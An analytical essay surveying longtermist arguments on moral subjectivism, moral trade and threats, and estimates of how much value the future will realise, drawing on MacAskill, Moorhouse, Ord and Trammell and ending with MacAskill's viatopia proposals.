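Subjectivism also raises the question of whether a subjectivist can call a future bad if everyone living in it approves of it. Suppose that in a thousand years society consists of solitary digital minds, each absorbed in mathematics. They have reflected at length and think their world is nearly perfect. Ruth, a subjectivist alive today, values friendship and family, and she would still think that world nearly worthless after reflecting for as long as she wanted.

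Street describes a similar case, in which two communities use the word "good" for different things because their attitudes differ. On a view that ties the word to each community's attitudes, they aren't contradicting each other, and no independent standard makes either of them right. The future might then have a value of 0.02 on Ruth's scale and 0.95 on its inhabitants' scale. Ruth can sincerely call it bad, but she can't say they are mistaken in calling it good.

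Ruth still has a reason to try to prevent a future without friendship and family, because she wants friendship and family themselves to last. But if she also cares about other people getting what they want, the inhabitants' approval of that future makes it better by her values too.

Approval also doesn't show that the inhabitants are right by their own standards. Street points out that an anti-realist can still recognise moral mistakes. For example, a man who thinks outsiders deserve worse treatment is mistaken if he would give up that belief after testing it against his other values. The digital minds might likewise approve of their world only because nobody had told them about friendship. But if their designers had made sure they would approve no matter how long they reflected, Ruth could object to what the designers did but couldn't say the minds were wrong.

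Whether there are moral facts changes the argument against freezing present values. A realist can say that past generations made moral mistakes and expect that we have made some too. A subjectivist can say that some of those people would have changed their minds if they had learned the nonmoral facts, and that she might too. So she has a reason to keep society's values open until she and the people she cares about have had time to reflect. She has much less reason to welcome later changes that she would still reject after reflecting, whereas a realist can hope that later generations will know better.

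## Whether trade between people with different values would be enough

People who still disagree after long reflection can bargain. MacAskill and Moorhouse think moral trade between a minority with the right view and everyone else is the most likely route to a near-best future, because most people would not have to agree about what is best or want to promote it. But this works only if the minority gets enough of what it values and nobody undermines the bargain.

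### How moral trade works

In *Moral Trade*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2015) defines moral trade as any trade that is possible because the parties have different moral views. In his main example, Victoria is a vegetarian because she wants animals to suffer less. Her friend Paul gives a tenth of his income to help people in poor countries, doesn't think animals matter morally, and eats meat because it is slightly more convenient. They agree that she will give 1% of her income to fight poverty for as long as he eats no meat. Each makes a small sacrifice, and each thinks the world is better as a result.

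People on opposite sides of an issue can trade too. Rebecca and Christopher each plan to give $1,000 to a charity, hers to fight a gun-control bill and his to support it. Their gifts would cancel out, so they agree to give the $2,000 to Oxfam instead. This can work even if each thinks their own side spends money twice as effectively as the other. Each then sees the two opposing gifts as a net gain of $500 for their own cause, so each prefers the trade if a dollar for Oxfam does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar for their own side.

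Such trades are rare, and Ord attributes this to a lack of trust. Victoria has to believe that Paul is keeping his promise. She can partly check this, and the two could put money in escrow that either would lose by cheating. She also has to believe that Paul would have kept eating meat without the deal. Contracts don't help with this, because nobody can observe what would have happened, and Paul may not know himself. This is one reason Ord doubts that moral trade could ever produce gains as large as those of ordinary trade.

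### Dividing up the galaxies

The case for much larger gains from trade rests on the size of the universe. In Forethought's essay on compromise, Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine that most people have common-sense moral views, on which a good society in the Milky Way achieves nearly all possible value, while a smaller group of total utilitarians wants as much happiness as possible. The majority could take the Milky Way and the utilitarians every other galaxy. With about 20 billion galaxies within reach, the utilitarians would give up one part in 20 billion of what they wanted.

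Suppose the utilitarians are 1% of the population and everyone starts with an equal share of all resources. If the utilitarians see little value in how other people use resources, the future without trade is worth about 0.01 on their scale. They could offer their 1% of the Milky Way in exchange for everyone else's claims to the distant galaxies. The majority could accept so little in return because it has almost no use for those galaxies and would get slightly more of the one it cares about. The future would then be worth nearly 1 to the utilitarians.

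People could also trade on differences other than location. Some groups might want planets like Earth, while others might want beautiful regions to preserve. Some might want goods soon, while others would wait. People more willing to take risks could buy cautious people's claims to a galaxy that aliens may already have settled. Moorhouse and MacAskill mostly imagine this bargaining happening before people have settled space widely, so the parties would exchange claims to resources that people had not yet reached.

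Two groups can also share the same resources. Moorhouse and MacAskill call two views resource-compatible if some use of the same resources would almost fully satisfy both, even though the best use on one view is mostly worthless on the other. For example, hedonists might care only about bliss, and another group mainly about wisdom. If each group takes half the resources and uses them only for what it values, each gets half of what it could have had. If they instead build one society whose members are both blissful and wise, and it achieves 90% of the possible bliss and wisdom, each gets 90%. Moorhouse and MacAskill call such a compromise a hybrid good.

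Trade could also correct some errors a rich and free society might make. If most people did not care about the welfare of digital minds but could improve it cheaply, a minority that did care could pay the majority to do so.

### When two views want the same matter

The gains from trade shrink when both parties have linear views, on which value grows in proportion to resources. Suppose one group wants all matter to produce one very specific experience, and another wants a different one. Both groups want every galaxy, so there are none that only one of them values. A hybrid is possible in principle, but probably no arrangement of matter would be close to the best on both views.

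Compromise still avoids the losses from fighting. Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, argued that agents with different values may each expect to do better by compromising than by fighting until one takes everything. If two equally strong groups with linear views fight, and the war destroys a tenth of all resources, each has an even chance of winning the remaining 90% and can expect 45%. If they divide everything peacefully, each gets 50%. A half share only just counts as mostly great, and only if both groups use their share perfectly. With three equal groups, each gets a third, which falls short.

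People with similar views are not always better trading partners. In Moorhouse and MacAskill's example, Annie and Bob both think worship is supremely important but worship different gods, while Claudia cares mostly about the environment. Annie and Bob have little to offer each other, because no act of worship serves both gods. Either of them could do better by trading with Claudia. Similarly, utilitarians who disagree about which pleasure is best might gain less from trading with each other than with environmentalists.

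If the right view is linear, its prospects therefore depend on how much its supporters control compared with everyone else who has linear wants. A rough guess in Forethought's essay is that if 1 in N people are altruists at the time of bargaining, altruists will be about 10 in N of the people with linear wants of any kind.

For N = 1,000, altruists are 0.1% of everyone and 1% of the people with linear wants. This assumes that a tenth of all people have linear wants and that every altruist is among them. The other 90% are easy to satisfy and will sell their distant galaxies cheaply. If the people with linear wants buy equal shares, the altruists end up with about 1% of all resources, ten times what they started with. But on their view the future is still worth only about 0.01. To get half of the resources this way, altruists would have to be 1 in 20 of the population, and they would all have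 to agree on the right view.

Moorhouse and MacAskill give reasons why the true figure could be higher or lower. Very few people today want anything on a cosmic scale, and those who do are unusually likely to be altruists. But AI-assisted reflection might lead many more people to linear views, and people who become very rich might satisfy all their selfish wants except those that have no limit. If half of everyone had linear wants, the altruists' share in the example would fall from 1% to 0.2%.

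### Goods that everyone values a little

A more recent proposal suggests that people with linear wants could gain far more from trade. But sharing a hybrid good can at most double what two such people with equal resources get, because each already has half the resources. A hundred people could gain a hundredfold only if some good were nearly the best use of resources on all hundred views, and such a good probably doesn't exist.

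*Moral public goods are a big deal* (Forethought, 2026) describes a society of a million people who each own a galaxy. Each can fill it with simulated copies of themselves or with flourishing civilisations. Everyone values a galaxy of civilisations a little, wherever it is. They value a galaxy of their own copies a thousand times as much, but do not care about other people's copies. Someone acting alone will choose copies. But if all million people agree to create civilisations, each person gives up one galaxy worth 1,000 units to them and gets a million galaxies worth one unit each. Everyone is then a thousand times better off by their own standards.

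The deal is worthwhile only if it includes more than a thousand people. This is a new reason to spread power widely, since a dictator with the same tastes would fill every galaxy with copies of himself. It also means people may not need to be very altruistic. If they all care even slightly about the same good and can coordinate, they might spend almost everything on it.

But each person would do better still if the others created civilisations while they kept their own galaxy for copies. One solution is a contract that takes effect only if everyone signs, but a single refusal would defeat it. If the contract requires only 90% of people to sign, each person can hope that enough others will. Superintelligent advisers might not solve this, because people could alter their own minds to stop caring about the shared good, and then nobody would ask them to contribute. Forethought therefore thinks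 that governments with the power to tax are currently the best way to fund such goods.

The result also depends on what people want. Some people might spend a fixed share of their income on shared goods, however much each dollar achieves, so making those goods effectively cheaper would not lead them to spend more. Charitable giving today looks more like this, since people rarely give more when they learn that a charity is highly effective.

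Even if people coordinated perfectly, they might put their resources into the wrong good. A nationalist who values benefits to her own nation a hundred times as much as benefits to humanity would rather make a deal with a billion compatriots than with all ten billion people. Humans might also agree to create minds like their own when other kinds of mind would get more joy from the same resources. If the shared good achieved a tenth of the possible value per unit of resources, the future would achieve at most a tenth of its possible value, however well people coordinated. Under the proposal, people wouldn't need to be strongly altruistic, but they would need to share at least a weak preference for the right good.

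Ord considered a similar worry, that moral trade might make the world worse according to a correct moral view that nobody held. He thought this unlikely because people's moral views probably cluster near the truth. His argument is less reassuring if the truth is as alien as Moorhouse and MacAskill expect it to be under moral realism. It also shows only that trade would tend to improve the world, and even a greatly improved future could be far from the best.

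### Threats

Bargaining also allows people to make threats. Suppose Bob cares deeply about animals and Alice does not. Alice could commit to mistreating large numbers of animals unless Bob gives her resources, which she would then spend on things he thinks worthless. If he gives in, he loses the resources, and if he refuses, the animals suffer. Either way, Bob would think the world better if Alice had never been there, whereas Victoria is glad that Paul was willing to make a deal.

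It can be hard to tell an offer from a threat, because the difference depends on what would have happened otherwise. Paying Alice to stop farming animals is moral trade if she already farms them for profit, but if she started in order to be paid to stop, she is extorting the payer. The same uncertainty makes it hard for Victoria to trust Paul. Ord notes a mild version of the problem, in which people start eating meat in the hope that somebody will pay them to stop.

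Better contracts could make threats more dangerous. A threat works only if the other party believes it, and carrying it out usually leaves the person who made it worse off. Technology that lets people bind themselves to keep promises could also let them bind themselves to carry out threats. If they misjudge how the other side will respond, the threatened harm happens even though nobody wanted it.

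Using even a small share of resources to carry out threats could outweigh a great deal of good. Suppose 2% of all resources go to carrying out threats, the other 98% go to the best possible use, and a unit of resources spent on bads counts 50 times as much as a unit spent on goods. On a linear view, the goods are worth 0.98 and the bads subtract 0.02 × 50 = 1. The total is −0.02, slightly worse than extinction. If goods and bads counted equally, it would be 0.96. The total falls below 0.5, and the future stops being mostly great, once bads count more than 24 times as much as goods.

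The example is generous because it assumes everything else goes as well as possible. In the example where altruists end up with 1% of resources, the goods are worth only 0.01 on their view. If bads count 50 times as much as goods, threats carried out with 0.02% of resources would cancel that value.

Threats can also do damage even when no one carries them out. People with the right moral view may be less willing than others to make threats, so they could lose most of their resources to people who make them.

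Extortion is already a crime, and courts can refuse to enforce contracts signed under duress. But Forethought's essay points out that no legal system rules out every threat to destroy something of value. It may be impossible to define such threats objectively or to get everyone to accept a definition. Moorhouse and MacAskill have not studied the problem closely, despite its importance. There is little public research on threats, partly because learning about them can make people more likely to use them.

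### The verdict for each kind of view

How much trade can help depends on which moral view is right. The table shows whether Moorhouse and MacAskill think trade would lead to a mostly-great future. The second column assumes that people use a small but significant share of resources to carry out threats, and the third assumes that they carry out no threats.

| If the right view has | Some threats carried out | No threats carried out |
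|---|---|---|
| A ceiling, with bads subtracted from goods and not weighing much more | Likely | Likely |
| A ceiling, with bads subtracted from goods and weighing much more | Unlikely | Likely |
| A ceiling and a floor at least as far from zero, with goods and bads counted separately | Unlikely, and worth zero at most | Likely |
| A ceiling and no floor, or a much deeper one, with goods and bads counted separately | Unlikely, and probably worse than extinction | Likely |
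| No ceiling, with bads not weighing much more than goods | Uncertain, and unlikely unless the view is resource-compatible with others | Unlikely, with the same exception |
| No ceiling, with bads weighing much more than goods | Unlikely | Unlikely |

The second row seems too pessimistic. Suppose again that 2% of resources go to threats, but that bads count 40 times as much as goods. Subtracting the bads from the goods leaves 0.98 − 0.8 = 0.18, which is a poor future on a linear view. But if one good star system is enough to come close to the ceiling, the future is near-best, because 18% of the reachable universe is far more than enough. On such a view, threats prevent a mostly-great future only when the bads cancel nearly all the goods.

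The third column may be too optimistic about views that count goods and bads separately, because on those views a single star system full of suffering could keep the future from being mostly great, whatever caused the suffering. Preventing threats would therefore not be enough, and people with such views would also have to pay everyone who caused suffering through carelessness or indifference to stop. That might be cheap, but a few refusals could still keep the future from being mostly great.

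Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that, since most kinds of view are vulnerable to threats, people should try hard to prevent threats, even if that requires considerable sacrifice. They also conclude that some views are so easy to satisfy that society should make sure to satisfy them. Giving a whole galaxy to each of a thousand such views would reduce the value of the future, according to a linear view, by only one part in 20 million.

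### Would cheap negotiation be enough?

Optimists expect AI to remove many practical obstacles to trade. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that AI could help people make iron-clad contracts, and could make the cost of reaching agreements tiny compared with the gains. *The Coasean Singularity?*, a chapter on AI agents in digital markets, also predicts that these agents will reduce such costs dramatically by searching, negotiating and buying for people. Obadia (2026), in a programme thesis for the British research agency ARIA, writes that AI is already making these costs collapse.

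Seb Krier, who works on policy at Google DeepMind, gives the fullest version of the argument in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, an essay he wrote in a personal capacity. He starts from the economist Ronald Coase's idea that a polluter and a neighbour could settle their dispute privately if bargaining were cheap and easy. He imagines everyone having an AI agent that knows their preferences and negotiates for them. A delivery company might pay the residents of a street for its lorry's fumes or send the lorry another way, and the agents of 10,000 residents could instantly form a coalition against a factory.

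Agents like these could help Victoria and Paul find each other and check that both were keeping their promises. They would be less help with people who hold out for more. Krier imagines a developer who needs every homeowner's consent, and proposes that the homeowners privately state the lowest price they would accept. Software then makes the developer a single offer, and everyone gets the same price. He argues that nobody would gain by exaggerating. That is true of most homeowners, but if all of them must consent, the one who asks for the most sets the price and may gain by asking for more.

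As a further safeguard, Krier proposes taxing people on the value they claim for their property. That might work, but only if someone can make unwilling owners pay. This leads back to Forethought's conclusion that governments may be needed to pay for goods that everyone values. A contract binds a ruler only if something the ruler doesn't control can enforce it, and Krier accepts that people with political power can't credibly promise not to exploit it, even if their agents coordinate perfectly.

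### Who is at the table, and when

Trade can serve the right moral view only if somebody with resources holds it. Suppose one person in a thousand would come to hold it. If ten people chosen at random control the future, there is a 1% chance that at least one of them would. The chance is 63% with a thousand people, and with ten thousand it is almost certain. People who seize power are not a random sample, and if MacAskill is right about what they tend to be like, the chance for a small group is probably even lower.

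Spreading power widely does not solve everything, because a majority can forbid what a minority values most. A future majority might ban the best kinds of experience even in galaxies its members would never visit, as countries now ban many recreational drugs.

A minority can sometimes avoid a ban by trading votes. Ord points out that a small party that holds the balance of power often supports a government's bills in return for the policy it cares about most. Voters also made trades in the 2000 US presidential election, when some supporters of Ralph Nader in closely contested states agreed to vote for Al Gore, and Gore supporters in safe states voted for Nader in return. A US appeals court later ruled that the constitution protects such swaps if they are honest and no money changes hands. But a minority can do this only if the majority needs its votes.

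How people make collective decisions also matters. Voters may choose a policy to show loyalty to their group, whatever they think of its merits. A procedure that satisfies everyone's preferences as far as possible can produce a very different result from one that combines everyone's best guesses about what is right.

The timing of the bargain may matter as much as its rules. Most people today would be satisfied with a comfortable and secure life, so they might give up their claims to distant galaxies for very little. Once they have all the comforts they want, they may value each additional galaxy as much as the last, and would then ask for much more in return. People also don't yet know what they would value after long reflection. Forethought's essay suggests that this could make them more willing to accept a fair procedure now than after they find out.

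Bargaining early is also risky, because the terms would reflect the present distribution of power and people might sell things they would later think priceless. The minority with the right view might not exist yet, because nobody has had time to work that view out. If the contracts are iron-clad, a bad early bargain would itself be a form of lock-in.

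## Estimates of how much of the possible value the future will realize

MacAskill combines his expectations about how much reflection and trade will help into a single estimate of Flourishing, the expected value of the future if humanity survives. He uses this estimate to compare preventing catastrophes with improving the future if none occurs.

### From under 1% to 5–10%

MacAskill's estimate rose from under 1% in 2022 to 5–10% in 2025. According to Forethought, he first raised it to nearly 10% after encountering some of the arguments about convergence and trade, then lowered it slightly after studying them more closely.

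These figures are his judgement of how much a set of philosophical arguments should change his view, not the results of a calculation. Nobody had observed anything new about the far future between 2022 and 2025, yet his estimate rose at least fivefold in that time, and a new argument could change it as much again.

Two other figures are close to his, but they support it only weakly. The toy model gives about 5% by multiplying five factors together. It would give about 14% with three factors and 0.9% with ten, and nobody knows the right number of factors. Christiano's guess comes to 10% only if Christiano's own values would lead to a best feasible future.

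An expected value of 10% also doesn't determine what a typical future is worth. Every surviving future could be worth about 10%, or one in ten could be near-best and the rest worth almost nothing.

Estimates of Flourishing depend on how much value people think the best feasible future contains, which each person sets at the 99.99th percentile of their own expectations. Suppose two people expect surviving futures to contain ten units of value on average. If one thinks the best feasible future contains 100 units and the other 1,000, their estimates of Flourishing are 10% and 1%, so the person who is more optimistic about what is possible has the lower estimate.

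The estimate depends even more on the moral view. On a linear view, a common-sense utopia around one star achieves about 10⁻²² of the possible value. In a written debate on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (Tremlett 2025), MacAskill wrote that anyone who believes in an upper bound on value probably does so on common-sense grounds. The bound would then be so low that the same utopia would be more than halfway to it. His 5–10% estimate therefore combines views on which the future would probably do very well with views on which it would achieve almost nothing, and it would change a great deal if he weighted them differently.

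### Comparing the two shortfalls

MacAskill supposes that Surviving is 80% and Flourishing is 10%, so the expected value of the future is 0.8 × 0.1, or 8% of the value of a best feasible future. Removing all risk of a catastrophe this century would raise it to 10%, a gain of 2 percentage points. Making every surviving future as good as the best feasible one would raise it to 80%, a gain of 72 percentage points, which is 36 times as much. Raising Flourishing from 10% to 12.5% would be worth as much as removing all the risk.

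In general, if S is Surviving and F is Flourishing, the second gain divided by the first is

[S / (1 − S)] × [(1 − F) / F].

This is greater than 1 whenever S is greater than F. The table gives the result for the figures in MacAskill's opening essay and in a supplement he wrote with the economist Philip Trammell.

| Surviving | Flourishing | Gain from removing all risk | Gain from perfecting surviving futures | Ratio |
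|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 50% | 17.5% | 32.5% | 1.9 |
| 80% | 10% | 2% | 72% | 36 |
| 95% | 5% | 0.25% | 90.25% | 361 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.01% | 98.01% | 9,801 |

MacAskill and Trammell treat the first and last rows as the ends of a reasonable range, and think the true ratio is around 100. MacAskill adds that someone who gives the extreme cases some weight may have an expected ratio much higher than their median ratio. But an average of ratios is a poor guide to action. If someone thinks the second and fourth rows are equally likely, the average of the two ratios is about 4,900. The average gains are 85% from perfecting surviving futures and 1% from removing all risk, so the first is about 85 times the second. The 4,900 figure comes almost entirely from a case in which there is hardly any risk to remove.

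The ratio also depends on the assumption that closing 1% of each shortfall is a fair comparison. If Surviving is 80% and Flourishing is 10%, this compares a rise of 0.2 percentage points in Surviving with a rise of 0.9 points in Flourishing. If both rise by one point, improving Flourishing is worth only 8 times as much as improving Surviving. For the last row of the table, the ratio falls from 9,801 to 99. MacAskill and Trammell prefer the proportional version because it fits a standard way of comparing problems, but it overstates the importance of the larger shortfall unless a percentage point of Flourishing is easier to gain.

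The value of closing either shortfall depends on the size of the other. If people had raised Flourishing to 100%, removing the 20% risk would be worth 20% of the best feasible future, ten times what it is worth now. So a society that made good progress on Flourishing would have more reason to protect itself.

The calculation also counts only the long-term future. A catastrophe this century could kill billions of people, and MacAskill accepts that special obligations to people alive today generally favour preventing one.

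### Which futures count as survival

In Tremlett's symposium, Moorhouse put the probability of extinction this century at much less than 1%, MacAskill at 1–5%, and Greg Colbourn, who campaigns for a worldwide pause in AI development, at about 90% without such a pause.

Much of the gap comes from what they counted as extinction. *Announcing*, the post that introduced the debate, defined it as the end of intelligent life originating on Earth, so if AI systems killed every human but were conscious and lived good lives, that counted as survival. Moorhouse could hardly imagine an AI catastrophe that left no AI behind. MacAskill estimated the chance of reaching a point after which nothing capable of technology would ever evolve on Earth again. Colbourn counted an AI takeover as extinction because he expected the AI systems to have no moral value. MacAskill thought it at least 80% likely that many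 conscious AIs would exist after a takeover, so he and Colbourn disagreed about machine consciousness as well as about danger.

MacAskill and Trammell use yet another definition, under which humanity survives unless something has happened that practically guarantees a future worth within 0.1 percentage points of zero. A takeover by AI systems that fill space with something worthless counts as a failure to survive. An AI takeover leading to a future worth 1% of the best would count as survival with low Flourishing. They admit that this can be unintuitive, since some human coups would also count as failures to survive and others as survival with low Flourishing.

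Moving this line can change the ratio tenfold without changing what anyone expects to happen. Suppose the 20% risk consists of a 3% chance of total extinction and a 17% chance of a worthless AI takeover. If both count as failing to survive, the ratio is 36. If the takeover instead counts as a surviving future worth nothing, preventing it improves Flourishing rather than Surviving. Surviving then rises to 97%, Flourishing falls to about 8.2%, and the ratio rises to about 360, while the expected value of the future is still 8%.

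The 0.1-point threshold also makes Surviving depend on a person's moral view. On a linear view, a rule that kept people in the Milky Way forever would count as a failure to survive, however happy and safe they were. Someone who holds a linear view and thinks such a rule is likely can't base an 80% estimate for Surviving on surveys about human extinction.

Forum members also voted on whether preventing extinction was a better use of additional effort than improving the futures in which humanity survives, and explained their votes in Tremlett (2025), *Discussion Thread*. William Kiely said that the official definition completely changed the meaning of the statement, so he ignored it. Owen Cotton-Barratt accepted the definition and voted for improving surviving futures, partly because he thought reducing AI risk was almost entirely a way of doing that. Two people who both wanted more work on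 AI safety could have voted on opposite sides, so the distribution of votes would be weaker evidence of how much value people expect than the reasons they gave.

### Who would fill the gap

Preventing extinction is worth less if somebody else would have used the resources well. MacAskill and Trammell think another species on Earth would more likely than not develop a civilisation if humans alone died out. They estimate perhaps a one in two chance that aliens would settle our part of the universe if no intelligent life from Earth did.

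They use a simple model to show how aliens affect Flourishing. Let f be Flourishing before taking aliens into account, and let A be the share of our resources that aliens would be expected to use if we were absent. If the two civilisations would split those resources evenly on meeting, use them equally well on average, and create value in proportion to resources, then

F = (f − fA/2) / (1 − fA/2).

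If f is 10% and A is one half, Flourishing falls to about 7.7%, because aliens would have done some of the same good without people. A best feasible future loses a much smaller fraction of its value this way. With Surviving still at 80%, the ratio rises from 36 to 48.

In the symposium, Maxime Riché cited his estimate that other civilisations would recover at least 84% of the resources we left unused. If they used them as well as we would, preventing our extinction would be worth less than a sixth of what it would be if those resources stayed unused. Riché said that the estimate depends on a disputed theory of rational choice, on which a decision here counts as evidence about what similar agents elsewhere will decide. Tyler John, an AI researcher, objected to treating civilisations as interchangeable because people can influence what humans do but not what aliens do. His objection is a good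 reason to try to make the human future better than an average alien one, but it doesn't show that the human future would be better without that effort.

The futures that people save from catastrophe may also be worse than average. MacAskill and Trammell imagine that the world is equally likely to be well run or badly run. In the well-run world, Flourishing is 19% and the risk of catastrophe is 2%. In the badly run world, Flourishing is 1% and the risk is 38%. Flourishing therefore averages 10% and the risk averages 20%. But if people have prevented a catastrophe, there is a 95% chance that they are in the badly run world, so the future they saved is worth only 1.9% on average. Removing all risk in both worlds would gain about 0.4% of the value of a best feasible future, rather than the 2% found by multiplying the two averages.

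MacAskill and Trammell also give an opposing argument. If it takes surprisingly little computing power to produce a capable mind, AI will advance faster and a takeover will be more likely. But people could also create more value with each computer, so the worlds where a takeover is most likely might also be the ones with the most to gain. MacAskill and Trammell find this argument less convincing but call the matter debatable. Their example uses invented probabilities, so it shows only how large the effect could be.

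### If the future may be bad

All these calculations assume that Flourishing is positive. If it is negative, reducing the risk of extinction does harm, and the ratio loses its meaning. MacAskill estimates in unpublished work that suffering and other bads should count for around four to ten times as much as goods. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a surviving civilisation devotes to suffering the resources that a best feasible future would devote to good lives. With a weight of ten, that chance alone would lower Flourishing by ten percentage points, enough to cancel his highest estimate of Flourishing. With a weight of four, it would lower Flourishing by four points.

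*Axiological Cluelessness* (2025), an unreviewed preprint, argues that we appear to have little or no idea whether the long-term future is good on balance. It finds that a strong form of this ignorance makes reducing existential risk less cost-effective than some global health charities. Someone can reject the strong form and still be unsure whether the future is good on balance. In Tremlett's thread, one voter thought the future was probably good, because spreading happiness through space seems little harder than just spreading through space, but found the historical record ambiguous. Another feared that people might treat digital minds as they now treat farm animals.

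Uncertainty about whether the future's value will be positive or negative weakens the case for preventing extinction more than the case for improving surviving futures. Raising Flourishing from −5% to zero adds as much value as raising it from 5% to 10%. But people who can't tell whether the future will be good may not know which changes would make it better.

Michael St Jules, an independent researcher, reached a similar priority from a different starting point. He doesn't think it is good in itself to create new people, even happy ones. On his view, preventing extinction mainly benefits the billions of people who would have died, while improving the future could benefit a far larger number who will exist anyway. He therefore rejects the 0-to-1 scale's assumption that extinction loses nearly everything of value.

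### Whether people can do anything about it

The main reply to the ratio of 36, and one MacAskill shares, is that the larger problem may be much harder to solve. Several voters preferred preventing extinction for this reason, including one who thought improving good futures was probably more important "but much less tractable". On the figures of 80% and 10%, work on Flourishing does at least as much good as the same effort spent on survival if the share of the Flourishing shortfall it closes is at least a thirty-sixth of the share of the survival shortfall that effort would close.

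Most people already want to avoid dying, but hardly anyone is looking to pay for the wise use of distant galaxies. The American government values a statistical life at about $10 million when it weighs the cost of safety measures. MacAskill and Trammell calculate that Americans should therefore be willing to pay over $1 trillion for a 0.1 percentage point cut in the risk of a catastrophe that would kill everyone in the country. They don't expect anyone to spend that much, but they think the figure shows a large demand for safety that better information could bring out. Participants in the symposium doubted this, because officials use the value of a statistical life to choose between small safety measures, and governments often spend far more or far less to save a life.

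People can also do more about survival without needing others to agree. A company or foundation can stockpile protective equipment, build bunkers or fund research on making AI safe. Rules on the rights of digital minds or the ownership of space need government action, and often agreement among several governments. Some improvements would also require people now alive to give up something they want, such as the free use of AI workers, and they may resist.

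The philosopher Andreas Mogensen pointed out in the symposium that extinction is permanent, while later generations can undo a change in values or institutions. He asked whether MacAskill's case depended on some kind of lock-in happening soon. MacAskill answered that lock-in this century was quite a bit more likely than extinction, and that today's choices about digital rights or space would matter mostly through their influence on a later lock-in. Mogensen's instinct was that extinction was at least as likely as lock-in. If a reform has only a 2% chance of affecting anything permanent, a ratio of 36 falls to 0.72, which reverses the order. But preventing extinction may not have a lasting effect either, since a civilisation saved this century may still destroy itself in the next.

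MacAskill and Trammell offer some reasons for optimism. One is that problems seldom differ enormously in difficulty. Suppose that each doubling of the resources spent on a typical problem solves a tenth of it. On a problem ten times harder, each doubling would solve only a hundredth, so solving a tenth would take about a thousand times the original resources. On a problem ten times easier, a single doubling would solve all of it, so few large problems that easy can still be unsolved. This supports a rough limit on how much difficulty varies, provided that progress follows such a curve, which it probably doesn't for problems that nobody knows how to begin.

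MacAskill and Trammell are more impressed by the growth of work on AI risk. A decade earlier there was almost nowhere to work on it or give money to it, and MacAskill was sceptical that anyone could make progress. Research and new organisations then made it an active field. But this is a single case, which people remember because the field grew. It shows that a neglected subject can attract money and talent, but not that those people have reduced the risk. Time may also be short, and they think new areas of this kind look better if artificial general intelligence is at least three years away, because fields take years to become useful.

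They guess that Flourishing is 10 to 100 times as neglected as survival and 10 to 100 times less tractable, and conclude that these two factors roughly cancel out. That would leave the difference in scale, which they put at about 100. Yet they claim only that the two problems are at least comparable in priority. This more modest conclusion is better, because the two factors cancel only if both are near the same point in their ranges. If Flourishing is 100 times as neglected and 10 times less tractable, working on it could be 1,000 times as valuable as working on survival, and if the figures are reversed, only 10 times. With the most cautious figures in their range, 65% for Surviving and 50% for Flourishing, it could be anywhere from 19 times to about a fifth as valuable, and at the low end preventing catastrophe is the better choice.

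## Proposals for keeping the best futures reachable without choosing one now

MacAskill thinks society should get into a good position to choose its future, and put off choosing until it knows more, rather than let its values drift or lock them in now. He compares this to adventurers lost in the wilderness, who may not know where they should end up but know they should climb to higher ground and look around.

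### Viatopia

MacAskill calls such a position viatopia, roughly "by way of this place". In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) he defines it as a stage society passes through while "on track for a near-best future", even if nobody yet knows what that future would be. A footnote to the version he posted for discussion, MacAskill (2026), *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, defines a viatopia more exactly, as a society whose expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible future. If Surviving is 80% and Flourishing is 10%, the present world's expected value is 8% of that best future's, and would have to rise about sixfold for the world to be a viatopia.

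The footnote's definition is weaker than the phrase "on track for a near-best future" suggests. A society with equal chances of reaching the best feasible future and going extinct qualifies, because its expected value is exactly 0.5. For people who don't think value can be measured on a scale, MacAskill offers another version, in which a viatopia very probably leads to a near-best future and very probably avoids an astronomically bad one. This version excludes such a society and fits the idea better.

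He describes the contents of a viatopia by extending an idea of the philosopher John Rawls, who listed "primary goods" that rational people want whatever else they want, such as health and freedom of thought. The equivalents for a whole society might be wealth, scientific knowledge, gains from trade, the ability to avoid war, and very little risk of catastrophe. These are not enough, because wealth and knowledge are as useful to a tyrant as to anyone else. MacAskill therefore adds conditions that help a society steer:

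- A wide variety of futures remain possible.
- People are able and willing to reflect on their values.
- Better arguments win public debates over time.
- Collective decisions help people get what they value.
- Nobody can easily overturn these arrangements.

MacAskill calls the list provisional. One commenter, David Mathers, noticed that it doesn't mention the concentration of power or wealth, though MacAskill's practical proposals begin with that issue.

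A utopia, by contrast, is a finished design. MacAskill points out that most of the ideal societies people have described since Plato's *Republic* now look dystopian, and he expects our own designs to look just as bad to later generations. He also rejects the opposite approach of fixing the most urgent problems one by one without a larger picture of where society should go, which Karl Popper called piecemeal engineering and the futurist Kevin Kelly calls protopianism. MacAskill doubts this would work during the arrival of superintelligence, when people will face many huge problems at once. They would have to decide, for example, whether to speed up AI to cure diseases or slow it down to gain wisdom and security first.

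The idea grew out of the "long reflection", which MacAskill and Ord had promoted. In a long reflection, humanity first makes itself safe from catastrophe and then debates what the best society would be before doing anything irreversible. MacAskill now treats this as one of several possible viatopias. He no longer assumes it has to be long, because superintelligent systems might do a great deal of thinking quickly. Another candidate is Robert Nozick's "meta-utopia", in which communities live by different ideals, anyone may leave, and nobody may impose an ideal on others.

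Mathers also asked why people who are bad at describing utopia should be any better at describing viatopia. MacAskill's analogies don't fully answer this. Travellers know that high ground helps because many have climbed it and found their way, but no society has ever gone from a viatopia to a near-best future, so the evidence is indirect. Some societies that allowed open argument have corrected serious errors, which shows that such societies can improve but not that they would reach half of the possible value.

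### Four measures and the failures they address

Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), also by MacAskill, proposes concrete steps. He warns that he has not examined them deeply and that many may be misguided or even harmful.

The first proposal is to make commitments explicitly temporary. New laws and institutions would lapse unless people renewed them after, say, 20 years. This is meant to prevent a generation that doesn't yet know the right answer from writing a law that AI systems then enforce forever. Thomas Jefferson argued that every constitution naturally expires after 19 years, because the earth belongs to the living. MacAskill's modern example is Intelsat, the international project that built the first global network of communications satellites. It started under interim agreements, which helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. Negotiations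 for permanent agreements began five years later, and those took effect four years after that.

MacAskill would use such clauses for the rights of AI systems, the use of space resources and perhaps the governance of a project to build AGI. He suggests that the period could also depend on how much computation society has done, since calendar time might be a poor measure. If AI compresses a century of progress into a decade, a 20-year law would span two centuries of change.

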